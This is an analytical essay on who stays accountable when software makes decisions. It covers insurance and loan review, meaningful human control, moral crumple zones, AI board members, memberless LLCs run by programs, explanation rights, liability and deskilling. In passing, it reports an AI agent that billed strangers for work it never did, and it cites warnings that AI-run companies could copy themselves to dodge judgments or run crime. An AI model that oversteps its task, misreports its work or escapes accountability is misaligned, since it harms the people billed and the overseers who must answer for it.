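Kasneci and Kasneci recommend minimum "review budgets" for safety-critical decisions, which would in effect limit how many cases one person may handle. If each reviewer handled 80 files a day, the 1,000 daily decisions would need 12 or 13 reviewers. Alan Muney, the doctor whose team created PxDx, told ProPublica that individual review would mean hiring many more medical directors and would add to the cost of medicine. That is true if the insurer wants to deny as many claims as before, but it could also go back to paying the small ones. Customers would bear part of the cost through higher premiums, which may be fair if patients no longer receive bills that their insurance should have covered.

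For loans, a strict limit would make the baker wait. The bank could avoid much of that delay by letting software approve applications and limiting only refusals, much as UnitedHealth says its coordinators can approve care without a doctor. This suits decisions where a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong approval, but it would be a poor rule for a government choosing who builds its bridges. A minimum time per case is also easy to fake, since a reviewer can open a file and leave it unread for six minutes, but planted errors would show whether she had read it.

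Staff who refuse need protection from more than dismissal. An insurer that never fires a nurse for disagreeing with its software can still pressure her with a bonus for agreeing or a monthly scorecard. Managers should therefore judge reviewers by auditing their decisions, not by their speed or how often they agree with the software. Audits would also catch a reviewer who turns people down out of prejudice. Even complete job security would not have helped Colleen Taylor's clients, because she could object but could not stop any letters. A stronger rule would let a reviewer's objection suspend the decision until someone more senior overrules the objection in a signed statement.

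California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another qualified health professional may do that, after considering the patient's own medical history and circumstances. California law had long reserved such denials for clinicians, and merely requiring a doctor would have changed nothing at Cigna, where doctors already signed the denials. The duty to consider the individual patient protects patients more, because a doctor cannot fulfil it without opening the file.

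SB 1120 does not set a minimum review time, limit caseloads or stop insurers from rewarding speed. Its value will depend on whether regulators ask for the computer records that show which files the doctors opened, and for how long. The law covers only state-supervised plans. Medicare Advantage plans come under federal rules, so even in California the law does not cover the patients for whom UnitedHealth uses nH Predict.

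## Who answers for a decision, and whether a company needs a human to run it

Even a reviewer with time to read and the power to refuse will sometimes sign a wrong decision, and the person it harms will want someone to answer for it. Suppose a delivery company uses software to count late deliveries. One driver has had 31 in three months, and the limit is 20. The software recommends dismissing him, and a manager signs the dismissal. It later emerges that 15 of the deliveries were late because the city had closed a bridge on his route.

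Responsibility for this dismissal could mean several things. The software, the manager, the city and whoever chose the limit all helped cause it, but hardly anyone would blame the city, because blame requires that someone should have known better and acted differently. Liability, a legal duty to pay or put things right, can fall on an employer even when no individual there deserves blame, and it doesn't pass to the software. Andon Labs, for example, is the formal employer at Andon Market, whatever its agent recommends. The driver may also want an explanation, which compensation does not provide.

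A company can settle one of these matters and leave the others open. It might pay the driver and close the case, although nobody there can explain what went wrong or has the job of fixing it. Next month it dismisses another driver who uses the same bridge. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on disaster-management technology, describes such gaps, following the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the decision to those affected or to the public, or nobody in a position to prevent the harm, which is the gap that matters most for the second driver.

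### Two conditions for control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out what it would take to keep a person answerable for what a machine does. They wrote mainly about weapons but meant their account to apply more widely. They start from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting under a powerful drug fails the first requirement, and someone acting after brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both requirements to people and machines acting together.

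Their first condition, tracking, requires the whole system, including its human operators, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. In their example, a program told photos of wolves from photos of huskies almost perfectly by looking for snow in the background. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. Good results on past cases therefore don't establish tracking, because the system must also give the right answer when the relevant facts change.

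The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them answerable for those effects.

The delivery company's software alone fails the tracking condition. The company's reason for dismissing drivers is presumably carelessness, but the software would have recommended dismissal whether the driver was careless or stuck at a closed bridge. The manager and the software together do respond to the company's reason if she would have asked the driver for his side and torn up the letter on hearing about the bridge, but not if she signs every letter she gets.

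Tracing can fail even when everyone is competent at their own job. The developer knows the software ignores road closures but assumes the manager will allow for them. The manager knows she will have to answer for the dismissal but believes the software already allows for closures. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it. The condition requires one person to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. The company could meet it by training the manager in the software's limits, or by having an operations director test the software and accept responsibility for its recommendations.

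On this account, a manager's signature is neither enough for control nor always necessary. The dismissals could be under meaningful human control without a manager signing each one if the software excluded lateness that drivers couldn't prevent, such as delays from road closures, and the operations director knew the software's remaining weaknesses and answered for them. That helps a company that can't review every decision, but it may not satisfy a driver who wanted somebody to hear his side.

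A company could meet both conditions and still do serious wrong. If it programmed its software to get rid of union organizers, the software would be tracking its owners' reasons, and the owners would know exactly what they were doing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, and regard control as necessary but not sufficient for good conduct. Control still matters in such a case because there is a guilty person to find. The account also leaves open whose reasons count and how reliably a system must respond to them, which is a harder problem for lawyers. Liu and Xu observe that meaningful human control still has no universally accepted definition, which makes it difficult to write into a statute.

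### The person nearest the machine

Blame often falls on someone who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and a pilot pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. American news reports focused more on the pilots' confusion than on the stall warning. The warning stopped when the plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading, and it sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct the angle. Airbus had already started replacing this type of sensor, but not yet on this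 plane. Elish argues that the certification rules made the outcome almost inevitable. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so a failed handover counts as the pilot's failure.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) predicts the same in medicine. If a chatbot recommended a drug that the patient must not take, the nurse whose job had become checking the chatbot would take the blame, while the company that supplied it would disclaim responsibility for any resulting harm.

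Experiments suggest that people tend to blame the human. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which 1,801 participants considered a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. Nothing indicated which member was at fault. On a 100-point scale, participants assigned the human between 7 and 14 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI system than when it was another person, even when asked to imagine that they were the human. This seems to be because people see AI as having less freedom to act otherwise. The studies covered only responsibility within the team, so they don't show how much people would assign to the bank or the software's maker.

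*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) did include people further up the organization. Its 780 participants read about an AI system that wrongly gave a hospital patient low priority, after which the patient died. They held the nurse about equally responsible whether she had to approve each decision or could only step in, although lawyers treat that difference as important. In the second experiment, people put more responsibility on the hospital's board and IT staff when the story didn't meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions, but no less on the nurse. The shift was small, explaining about 2% to 3% of the variation in the ratings. A company that expects its managers to escape blame because it designed the system badly would therefore be relying on a distinction that most people don't make.

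Elish herself points out one limit of her idea. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known anything was wrong, and investigators had already traced the accidents to the manufacturer by the time they became public. Crumple zones are more likely after a sudden, public disaster in which the operator visibly did something.

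The idea can also excuse too much. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. The software had failed to recognize her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while the software was driving. But the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show at the time, according to Champagne and Tonkens (2023). Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser offense and received probation. They did not charge Uber. Vasquez deserved some blame because her job was to watch the road and she could have braked. Uber deserved some too, because it chose to disable the emergency braking and rely instead on one person doing a boring job.

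A fairer way to judge the manager is to ask whether a competent and attentive person in her position would have saved the driver. If the screen showed only "31, limit 20" and she had thirty seconds, such a person probably wouldn't have, and the blame belongs to whoever arranged her work. If the driver's letter about the bridge was in the file and she had an afternoon, she deserves the blame. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* recommends logging what the operator could see when she approved a decision, as well as the decision itself. An investigator needs that log to find out afterwards which case applied.

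A different reply, published on AIhub, a website about AI research, is that Elish's account misses the harm done to workers before anything goes wrong. When people correct an AI system's mistakes, their employer may treat their objections as training data and credit the software for being reliable. These workers keep the system working but have no authority to fix it. Colleen Taylor, who warned her superiors about false Robodebt claims, was in a similar position, though no one made her the scapegoat.

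Champagne and Tonkens suggest filling the responsibility gap by having someone volunteer in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous machine does. Albania has done something like this by making its prime minister directly responsible for Diella, its AI minister. This works best when the volunteer can switch the machine off, because otherwise they have only agreed to take the blame for something they can't stop.

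### What directors may hand over

A company's directors have agreed to answer for it, and in some places the law requires some or all of them to be human. Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs most of the largest US companies, puts a corporation's business under the direction of a board of one or more members, each of whom must be "a natural person", meaning a human being. In Britain, the *Companies Act 2006* requires every company to have at least one human director and allows other companies to fill the remaining seats. Parliament has since passed a stricter rule requiring all directors to be human unless regulations allow an exception, but most of it is still not in force.

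Human directors may delegate a great deal. Courts usually leave a decision alone if the directors were honest, informed and free of conflicts of interest, a principle that American lawyers call the business judgment rule. Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, explains that a board may pass decisions to officers and employees but must still organize and supervise that work, and may not abdicate. The board of the baker's bank could therefore let software decide every small loan under a policy that the directors understand and review, but it could not agree in advance to adopt whatever lending policy the software proposes.

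The line between delegating and abdicating is hard to draw. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), a shareholder complained that a chief executive's contract entitled him to a large payment if the board interfered unreasonably with his management. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not abdication, because the directors could still overrule him, even if that would be expensive. A board that always follows an excellent AI system because disagreeing with it costs money could make the same defense. Montagnani and Passador (2026) are stricter, and think courts should defer to directors only where AI informs human judgment, not where it replaces it.

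Delaware also protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, or on reports from officers, employees and outside experts whom the company selected with reasonable care. The provision refers to persons, so it fits AI systems badly. A cautious board would have an employee check and present the system's analysis, so that the directors rely on the employee. The employee might review the analysis properly or might only be another person to blame if it is wrong.

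Delaware directors must also monitor their company for problems. Since the *Caremark* case of 1996, they have risked personal liability if they make no real effort to set up a system for reporting problems, or knowingly ignore its warnings. Shareholders rarely win such cases, because they must prove more than honest incompetence. According to an analysis in Oxford Law Blogs (2026), using AI does not remove this duty, but it creates fuller records from which a court can judge whether directors paid attention. As of May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on a claim that directors failed to oversee AI, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026).

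Some scholars would drop the requirement for human directors. The law professor Stephen Bainbridge, writing in Oxford Law Blogs (2017), argues that it prevents companies from hiring a specialist firm to serve as their board. Daeenabi, in the *Hastings Law Journal*, wants to let US corporations appoint AI directors as well as human and corporate ones. A specialist firm would have its own money and reputation to lose, which may make it a better target for a lawsuit than a retired executive. An AI director would have neither unless someone gave it assets or insurance, and a court can't imprison it or deter it with the threat of prison.

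### Software with a seat on the board

A few organizations have announced AI board members anyway. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, said that a program called VITAL had joined its board. Legally, VITAL was at most an observer, but the firm's partners agreed not to make investments that its analysis did not support, which gave it something close to a veto. In 2024 International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, appointed an AI system called Aiden Insight as an observer without a vote.

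Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's state investment fund, went further in October 2025 when it announced that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board with a vote. On a board with eight human members, the AI's vote would change the result only when the humans split four to four, and boards seldom split. Even then, the vote would not count in Delaware, because the statute requires a majority of the directors present and software can't be a director. Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies also reserves board seats for natural persons, so unless a special rule covers the fund, an opponent could challenge any decision that depended on SKAI's vote.

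SKAI's advice probably matters more than its vote. If all eight human members read its analysis before the meeting, the analysis may influence their votes as well as SKAI's own. That influence would be just as strong if SKAI had no seat, and the human members would be just as liable for their decisions. One possible advantage of a seat is that the minutes would show when the board disagreed with the software.

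### A company with no members

A limited liability company (LLC) is a simpler American business form, owned by "members" who can arrange its management almost as they like. It does not need a board. In *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015), the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that this freedom lets software control a company with no people in it:

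1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement, the company's private rulebook.
3. The agreement commits the company to act as a particular program decides.
4. She withdraws, leaving no members.

The program does not become a legal person at any point. It controls one, which can own property, sign contracts and sue.

The model statute that many states have adopted dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argues that the founder can override this rule in the operating agreement before she leaves, because the statute lists the rules that an agreement may not change and this one is not on the list. If a court rejected that argument, she could form two LLCs and make each the sole member of the other. Each would then have a member, but neither would have a human member.

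Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, disputed this reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). He argued that legislators plainly expected LLCs to have members, and that a judge would be reluctant to conclude that they had accidentally authorized ownerless companies run by software. Bayern replied in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) that such predictions reflect dislike of the result more than interpretation of the statutes. Bayern's reading follows the text closely, but judges also consider a statute's purpose, and no court appears to have decided the matter.

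It is also unclear who would bring the case. Under the model statute, a member asks a court to dissolve an LLC for acting unlawfully, but this LLC has no members. State officials can dissolve a company that doesn't pay its fees, file its reports or keep an agent to receive legal papers, but software could pay for all of that. Banks may be a bigger obstacle than judges, because they have generally had to identify a human who controls a company before opening its account, and a bank could close the account if it learned that this person had left.

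Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, thinks Bayern is right about the law and finds the result alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) he argues that companies without human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, because they have no one to imprison. A legal identity would let the software trade and build up wealth without revealing that it is software. Governments would struggle to stop this because they often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can move to another state or country if one tightens its rules. In March 2025 the US Treasury made it harder to identify who controls a company by exempting American companies from a new duty to report their owners.

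LoPucki's warning depends on software that can run a criminal business for years, which the agents at Andon Market could not have done. But a less capable program could do harm in the same way as any thinly funded company. If a company earns $50,000 a year and has a 5% chance each year of causing $2 million of damage, the expected harm is $100,000 a year, twice what it earns. If it holds only $20,000, it can pay its victims no more than that, so its own expected loss is $1,000 a year and it will carry on. Human owners also have limited liability, but a court can jail them for fraud or ban them from running another company. Compulsory insurance would help in both cases, because an insurer covering the full damage would charge at least $100,000 a year and the company would never open.

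Delaware is considering whether to let AI run companies openly. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposal under which an AI agent could operate through a new kind of entity, the Artificial Intelligence Company, which could sign contracts, own property and be sued. The companies would operate in a sandbox, a trial supervised by regulators. *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business* (Cawley, 2026) reports that each would need only one human. That is one more than Bayern's LLC needs, and the same number that a Delaware corporation already needs on its board. How much this requirement achieves depends largely on whether that person could stop the agent or would only take the blame.

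The plan has met resistance. On October 26, 2026, James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about it, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). In November, Quinn (2026) wrote in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that transparency was a big unresolved issue. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* that two researchers have also warned that AI-run companies could escape accountability by copying themselves. A victim might win a judgment against one company while the same software carried on in another. People who run fraudulent companies already move between companies like this, but more slowly, and investigators can follow them. A register that recorded which software runs each company would let investigators follow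 the program too.

### Reasons for the person affected

The delivery driver may care more about why he lost his job than about who sits on the board. Most US states allow employers to dismiss workers without giving reasons. In the European Union he has a better claim to an explanation, which the Court of Justice explained in February 2025 in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company.

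A mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract worth about €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her creditworthiness too low. She asked how it had reached that result, and Dun & Bradstreet resisted, citing trade secrets. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into the result. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complicated formula or a list of every step in the calculation would not be, because she could not understand either. If a company claims that an explanation would expose a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the person's rights against the company's.

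For the driver, an explanation of this kind might be that the software would not have recommended dismissal if he had made 11 fewer late deliveries. This is short, reveals little about the program and gives him grounds to contest the dismissal. The bridge caused 15 of his late deliveries, and without them he would have had 16, well under the limit. The explanation would not tell him why the limit is 20, or whether counting late deliveries is a sensible way to judge drivers. Someone at the company made those choices, and only a person who understands them can defend them.

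Like the other rights tied to Article 22 of the GDPR, this right does not apply if the manager's involvement is meaningful, even if she relied heavily on the software. Article 86 of the AI Act narrows this gap by providing for an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision with serious effects, even if the decision was not fully automated.

Newer systems' decisions are harder to explain honestly. A scoring program can recalculate a result with different data, but a company that uses an AI agent may be tempted to ask the agent why it acted. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) warns that the answer is a story composed afterwards, and argues that regulators should accept only records that the surrounding computer system made at the time. The company could also run the driver's file through the agent a hundred times with the bridge closure mentioned and a hundred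 times without it. If the recommendations hardly differed, the driver would know that his excuse had almost no effect on the agent's decision.

### Paying for what an agent does

In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a man whose grandmother had died that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount later, which was not the airline's policy. When he took the airline to a tribunal, it argued in effect that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal called this argument remarkable and made Air Canada pay. *Principals* (D’Souza, 2026), an essay published by the AI company Boardy, uses the case to argue that the economy needs AI systems that can take responsibility themselves. The case better supports keeping responsibility with the company, because the passenger got his money from a solvent airline that was liable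 for what its chatbot said. A chatbot with its own legal identity but no money could not have paid him.

California has made the tribunal's answer a general rule. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The victim must still prove the rest of the case, including fault where the law requires it. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* proposes going further and making firms strictly liable, so that they would pay for harm their agents cause even if they had been careful. Victims would no longer have to find out what went wrong inside a program, but the rule would also discourage some uses that do more good than harm.

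Lawmakers must also decide how to divide the cost between the company that uses an agent and the one that built it. Imagine that a flaw costs each of 5,000 delivery companies $500 a year, and the developer could repair it for $1 million. The repair would save the companies $2.5 million a year, but no single one would pay for it. Making the developer liable gives it a reason to repair the flaw. But the developer doesn't know about the bridge and didn't choose the limit of 20, so some of the liability has to stay with the company that uses the agent.

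The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer, reports that the bill has one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Such a rule would fit the case of the agent that billed strangers for work it had never done, since nobody had asked it to. It would probably do little for the driver, because the software that recommended his dismissal counted late deliveries and compared them with a limit, as his employer intended.

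## Keeping the skill and the means to take decisions back

Paying the dismissed driver would not prevent the next wrong dismissal. If the delivery company stops trusting its software, it may want its managers to judge drivers themselves again. For that it needs the right to stop the software, managers who can do the work without it, and the records, data and contracts that let them start. An organization that has all of these can reverse its automation.

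A stop button lets a company halt the software, but it doesn't give the company the skill or the means to make the decisions itself. Suppose the company presses it after four years in which its managers have signed the software's letters. They have never had to work out for themselves whether a driver is careless or unlucky. The delivery records are on the supplier's servers in a format that only the supplier's program can read, and the contract runs for another 18 months. The bad recommendations stop, but nobody can judge the drivers, so the company will probably switch the software back on.

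How long the work can wait matters. A stock exchange can halt trading for 15 minutes with little harm, and the delivery company could go a month without dismissing anyone. An insurer whose customers have water coming through the ceiling can wait a few days at most.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegating decisions to an AI system does not in itself disempower people, because they may keep effective decision rights, options for replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A firm will notice if it loses its decision rights, because they are written down, but it can lose the ability to replace the system without noticing, because nobody relies on that ability while the system works.

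### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how people lose the ability to take over from a machine. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Engineers automate a plant partly because they think its operators are unreliable, but they leave the operators the tasks they don't know how to automate. The operators then have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

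Automation removes the practice that prepared operators to take over. Manual skills deteriorate without use, and people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often. When operators have to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual, despite being out of practice. They also don't know what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who takes over in an emergency has to act before they can do that.

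An insurer's software might settle claims for burst pipes and stolen bicycles while human claims handlers get the suspicious fires. An experienced handler recognizes a suspicious fire partly because she has seen hundreds of ordinary ones. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

Comparing claims handlers to pilots and plant operators has limits. A claims handler can spend an hour thinking or ask a colleague, which a pilot often can't. She also works on difficult claims every day, while a plant operator may wait months for an emergency. But Bainbridge's reasoning implies that human skill becomes more expensive to keep as automation improves. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the most spending on training.

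### Colonoscopies in Poland, Norway and Japan

The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the system switched on automatically on some days and off on others.

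The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the change with 648 from the three months after it, all done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients. All 19 doctors were experienced and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

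However, the later patients were slightly younger than the earlier ones, and a larger share were men. Younger people have fewer adenomas, while men have more than women. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline, but they could not adjust for everything that changed when Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022. The centers then took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a review of the study, adds that nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find.

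Two other results make a large loss of skill doubtful. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per patient as before. When they used the AI in the later period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the 28.4% they had achieved without it in the earlier period. Either they had become worse even with the AI's help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

A Norwegian trial then tested what happens after doctors stop using the AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. The experienced doctors' rate was 28.3% before and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The less experienced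 doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but most of the increase disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors, because the three with the lowest rates at the start did few of the later examinations. The less experienced doctors were also gaining experience during the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese hospital for three years with AI in half its examination rooms. Adenoma detection did not decline in the rooms without AI. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, points out that doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in those rooms. It suggests the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. If so, a hospital that tracked only its overall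 adenoma count would miss the problem.

The Polish and Norwegian results can both be right. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. Doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience are unlikely to forget in three months how to find an adenoma, but they might look less carefully when they are used to having help. If so, the effect could fade at a hospital that gives up AI for good, but doctors whose AI system suddenly fails would be in the same position as the Polish ones.

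### Accountants who had forgotten

The clearest case in office work involves much older software. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a Finnish firm with almost 1,000 employees that had automated its accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. In 2015 the firm dropped the program to simplify its computer systems. The replacement did much less, so the accountants had to calculate depreciation in spreadsheets.

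The accountants had forgotten how to do the work themselves. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), a later paper by the same team, three experienced accountants said they were struggling. Accountants mostly learned the work by doing it, because the law gave little practical guidance on the figures, and they had not done it for at least seven years. They had to relearn it on the job. The firm had the right to stop the program and had a replacement ready, but it had not checked whether its staff could still do the work. The paper warns that workers and managers may both fail to notice such a loss while the software is running.

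The study covers one firm, and it relies on interviews because nobody had tested the accountants beforehand. It also shows that people can regain a skill, at least when some of them once had it and the work can be delayed.

Most evidence about newer AI comes from short tasks. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), some participants had AI help with reading comprehension and then lost it. They solved 76% of the last three problems, compared with 89% for people who had never had help, and skipped more of them. *Brainrot* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which novice software engineers who had AI help understood and debugged code less well. People don't lose a professional skill in one session, so these results are better evidence about effort and learning than about forgetting.

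*Resume-ing Control* (2026) is based on interviews with recruiters, whose judgments are closer to a manager's. Many said they were reluctant to do tasks by hand or found it difficult, and one said of reading résumés, "I'm not going to read that." Some junior recruiters feared they could not do parts of their job without AI. The juniors are a bigger concern because they may never have learned these skills, whereas a reluctant recruiter could still read a résumé if she had to.

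### Where the next judges come from

A firm can also lose its ability to take decisions back by not hiring beginners. If a loan officer needs eight years to learn to judge businesses well, a bank that stops taking trainees in 2026 may not notice a shortage until 2034.

Several studies suggest that employers are hiring fewer young people for work that AI can do. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, a large US payroll company, and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations had no similar decline. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini, 2025) found that US firms adopting generative AI cut junior employment relative to other firms, mostly by hiring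 less. *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), by the Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory, found no systematic rise in unemployment in exposed occupations, but tentative signs that hiring of young people had slowed.

The cause of the decline is disputed. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when interest rates were rising and technology companies were ending a hiring boom. A change in US tax law that year had made it more expensive to employ software developers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the decline when they left out technology firms and allowed for shocks that affect a whole company, which weakens these explanations but doesn't rule them out. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution reported in October 2025 that AI had caused no discernible disruption in the labor market as a whole, but there could still be a decline for one age group in some occupations.

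The cause of the decline matters to the supply of future judges mainly because it affects how long the decline will last. If high interest rates caused it, hiring should recover when rates fall, and the profession will have a few years with fewer trainees. If firms have found that AI does a trainee's work more cheaply, they have no reason to resume hiring. Each firm may also hope to hire experienced people trained by its rivals, but this fails if the rivals hope to do the same.

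An organization that trains fewer people may still have enough experts. A bank that automates most of its lending needs fewer loan officers, and a trainee who works on difficult cases with a good teacher may learn faster than one who spends her time entering data. But the bank has to pay for that teaching, whereas trainees used to learn partly by doing routine work that the bank needed anyway.

### Practice and rehearsal

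Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator if that was impossible. Airlines face the same problem, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged them to have pilots fly by hand more often. Offices can do this more easily than plants or airlines. A claims handler can decide a few routine claims a week without seeing the software's answer, or practice on old claims.

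The doctors in the Polish study did almost half of their later colonoscopies without AI, so if the decline was real, regular unaided practice did not prevent it. Practice may not be enough without feedback. Bainbridge argued that people develop working knowledge only by using it and finding out how well it worked, and a doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out. The insurer, however, can tell its handlers which practice claims they got wrong.

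Changing how people use AI may also help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that giving people feedback on their own thinking made them let an AI assistant answer for them less often. But neither this feedback nor earlier methods, such as an assistant that asks questions instead of answering them, have made people better at working without AI than those who never had it.

Rehearsing a failure tests the organization as well as individual skill. If an insurer turns its software off for a day, it may discover that only the software knows which customers have already received a payment. Rehearsals reveal such gaps better than they prepare people for surprises, because nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has imagined. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general strategies. Kasneci and Kasneci also want organizations to decide in advance how much failure would make them go back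 to an earlier arrangement. Without such a threshold, managers may keep waiting for the next software update. An insurer could decide, for example, to return refusals to its staff if an audit finds that more than 3% of refusals are wrong.

### A week of claims by hand

The number of claims handlers an insurer must keep depends on what it wants them to be able to do. In an invented example, an insurer receives 10,000 claims a week. Its software settles 9,000 routine claims and passes 1,000 difficult ones to staff. A difficult claim takes a handler 90 minutes, and a routine one takes 30 minutes if the handler is in practice and 45 if not. If each handler spends 30 hours a week on claims, the insurer needs 1,000 × 1.5 / 30 = 50 handlers in a normal week.

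Then the software fails for a week. The staff could try to settle every claim, or spend two minutes sorting each one and settle only those that are urgent. Suppose 1,350 of the routine claims and 400 of the difficult ones are urgent.

| Work for the week | Hours | Handlers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal week, with software | 1,500 | 50 |
| Settle all 10,000 claims, staff in practice | 6,000 | 200 |
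| Settle all 10,000 claims, staff out of practice | 8,250 | 275 |
| Sort all claims and settle the urgent ones, staff in practice | 1,608 | 54 |
| Sort all claims and settle the urgent ones, staff out of practice | 1,946 | 65 |

An insurer could afford to keep 54 handlers, but few would keep 200, because that would mean paying 150 people to wait for a failure. In a normal week the four extra handlers free up 120 hours, enough for the staff to settle 240 routine claims by hand and get a little over two hours of practice each. It is a guess that two hours a week is enough to keep them in practice. If it isn't, the insurer needs 65 people for the same emergency, 11 more than it has.

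A staffing minimum based on this calculation would cover a short failure. At the end of the week, 8,250 claims would still be waiting, and some would become urgent as roofs kept leaking. If the insurer wanted to stop using the software permanently, it would need another 146 handlers and would have to keep the software running while it found and trained them.

### Exit plans

European Union law already requires financial firms to plan for leaving a technology supplier. The Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. For each technology service that supports a critical or important function, a firm must have a documented plan for ending the service without disrupting its business, and must test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically. The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the firm will move its data.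 The contract must also provide a transition period during which the supplier keeps the service running.

These rules deal well with the records, data and contracts. A contract that followed them would have let the delivery company recover its records in a usable form and keep the old service while it prepared. But the law doesn't apply to delivery companies, and its exit rules don't cover software that a bank or insurer has built for itself.

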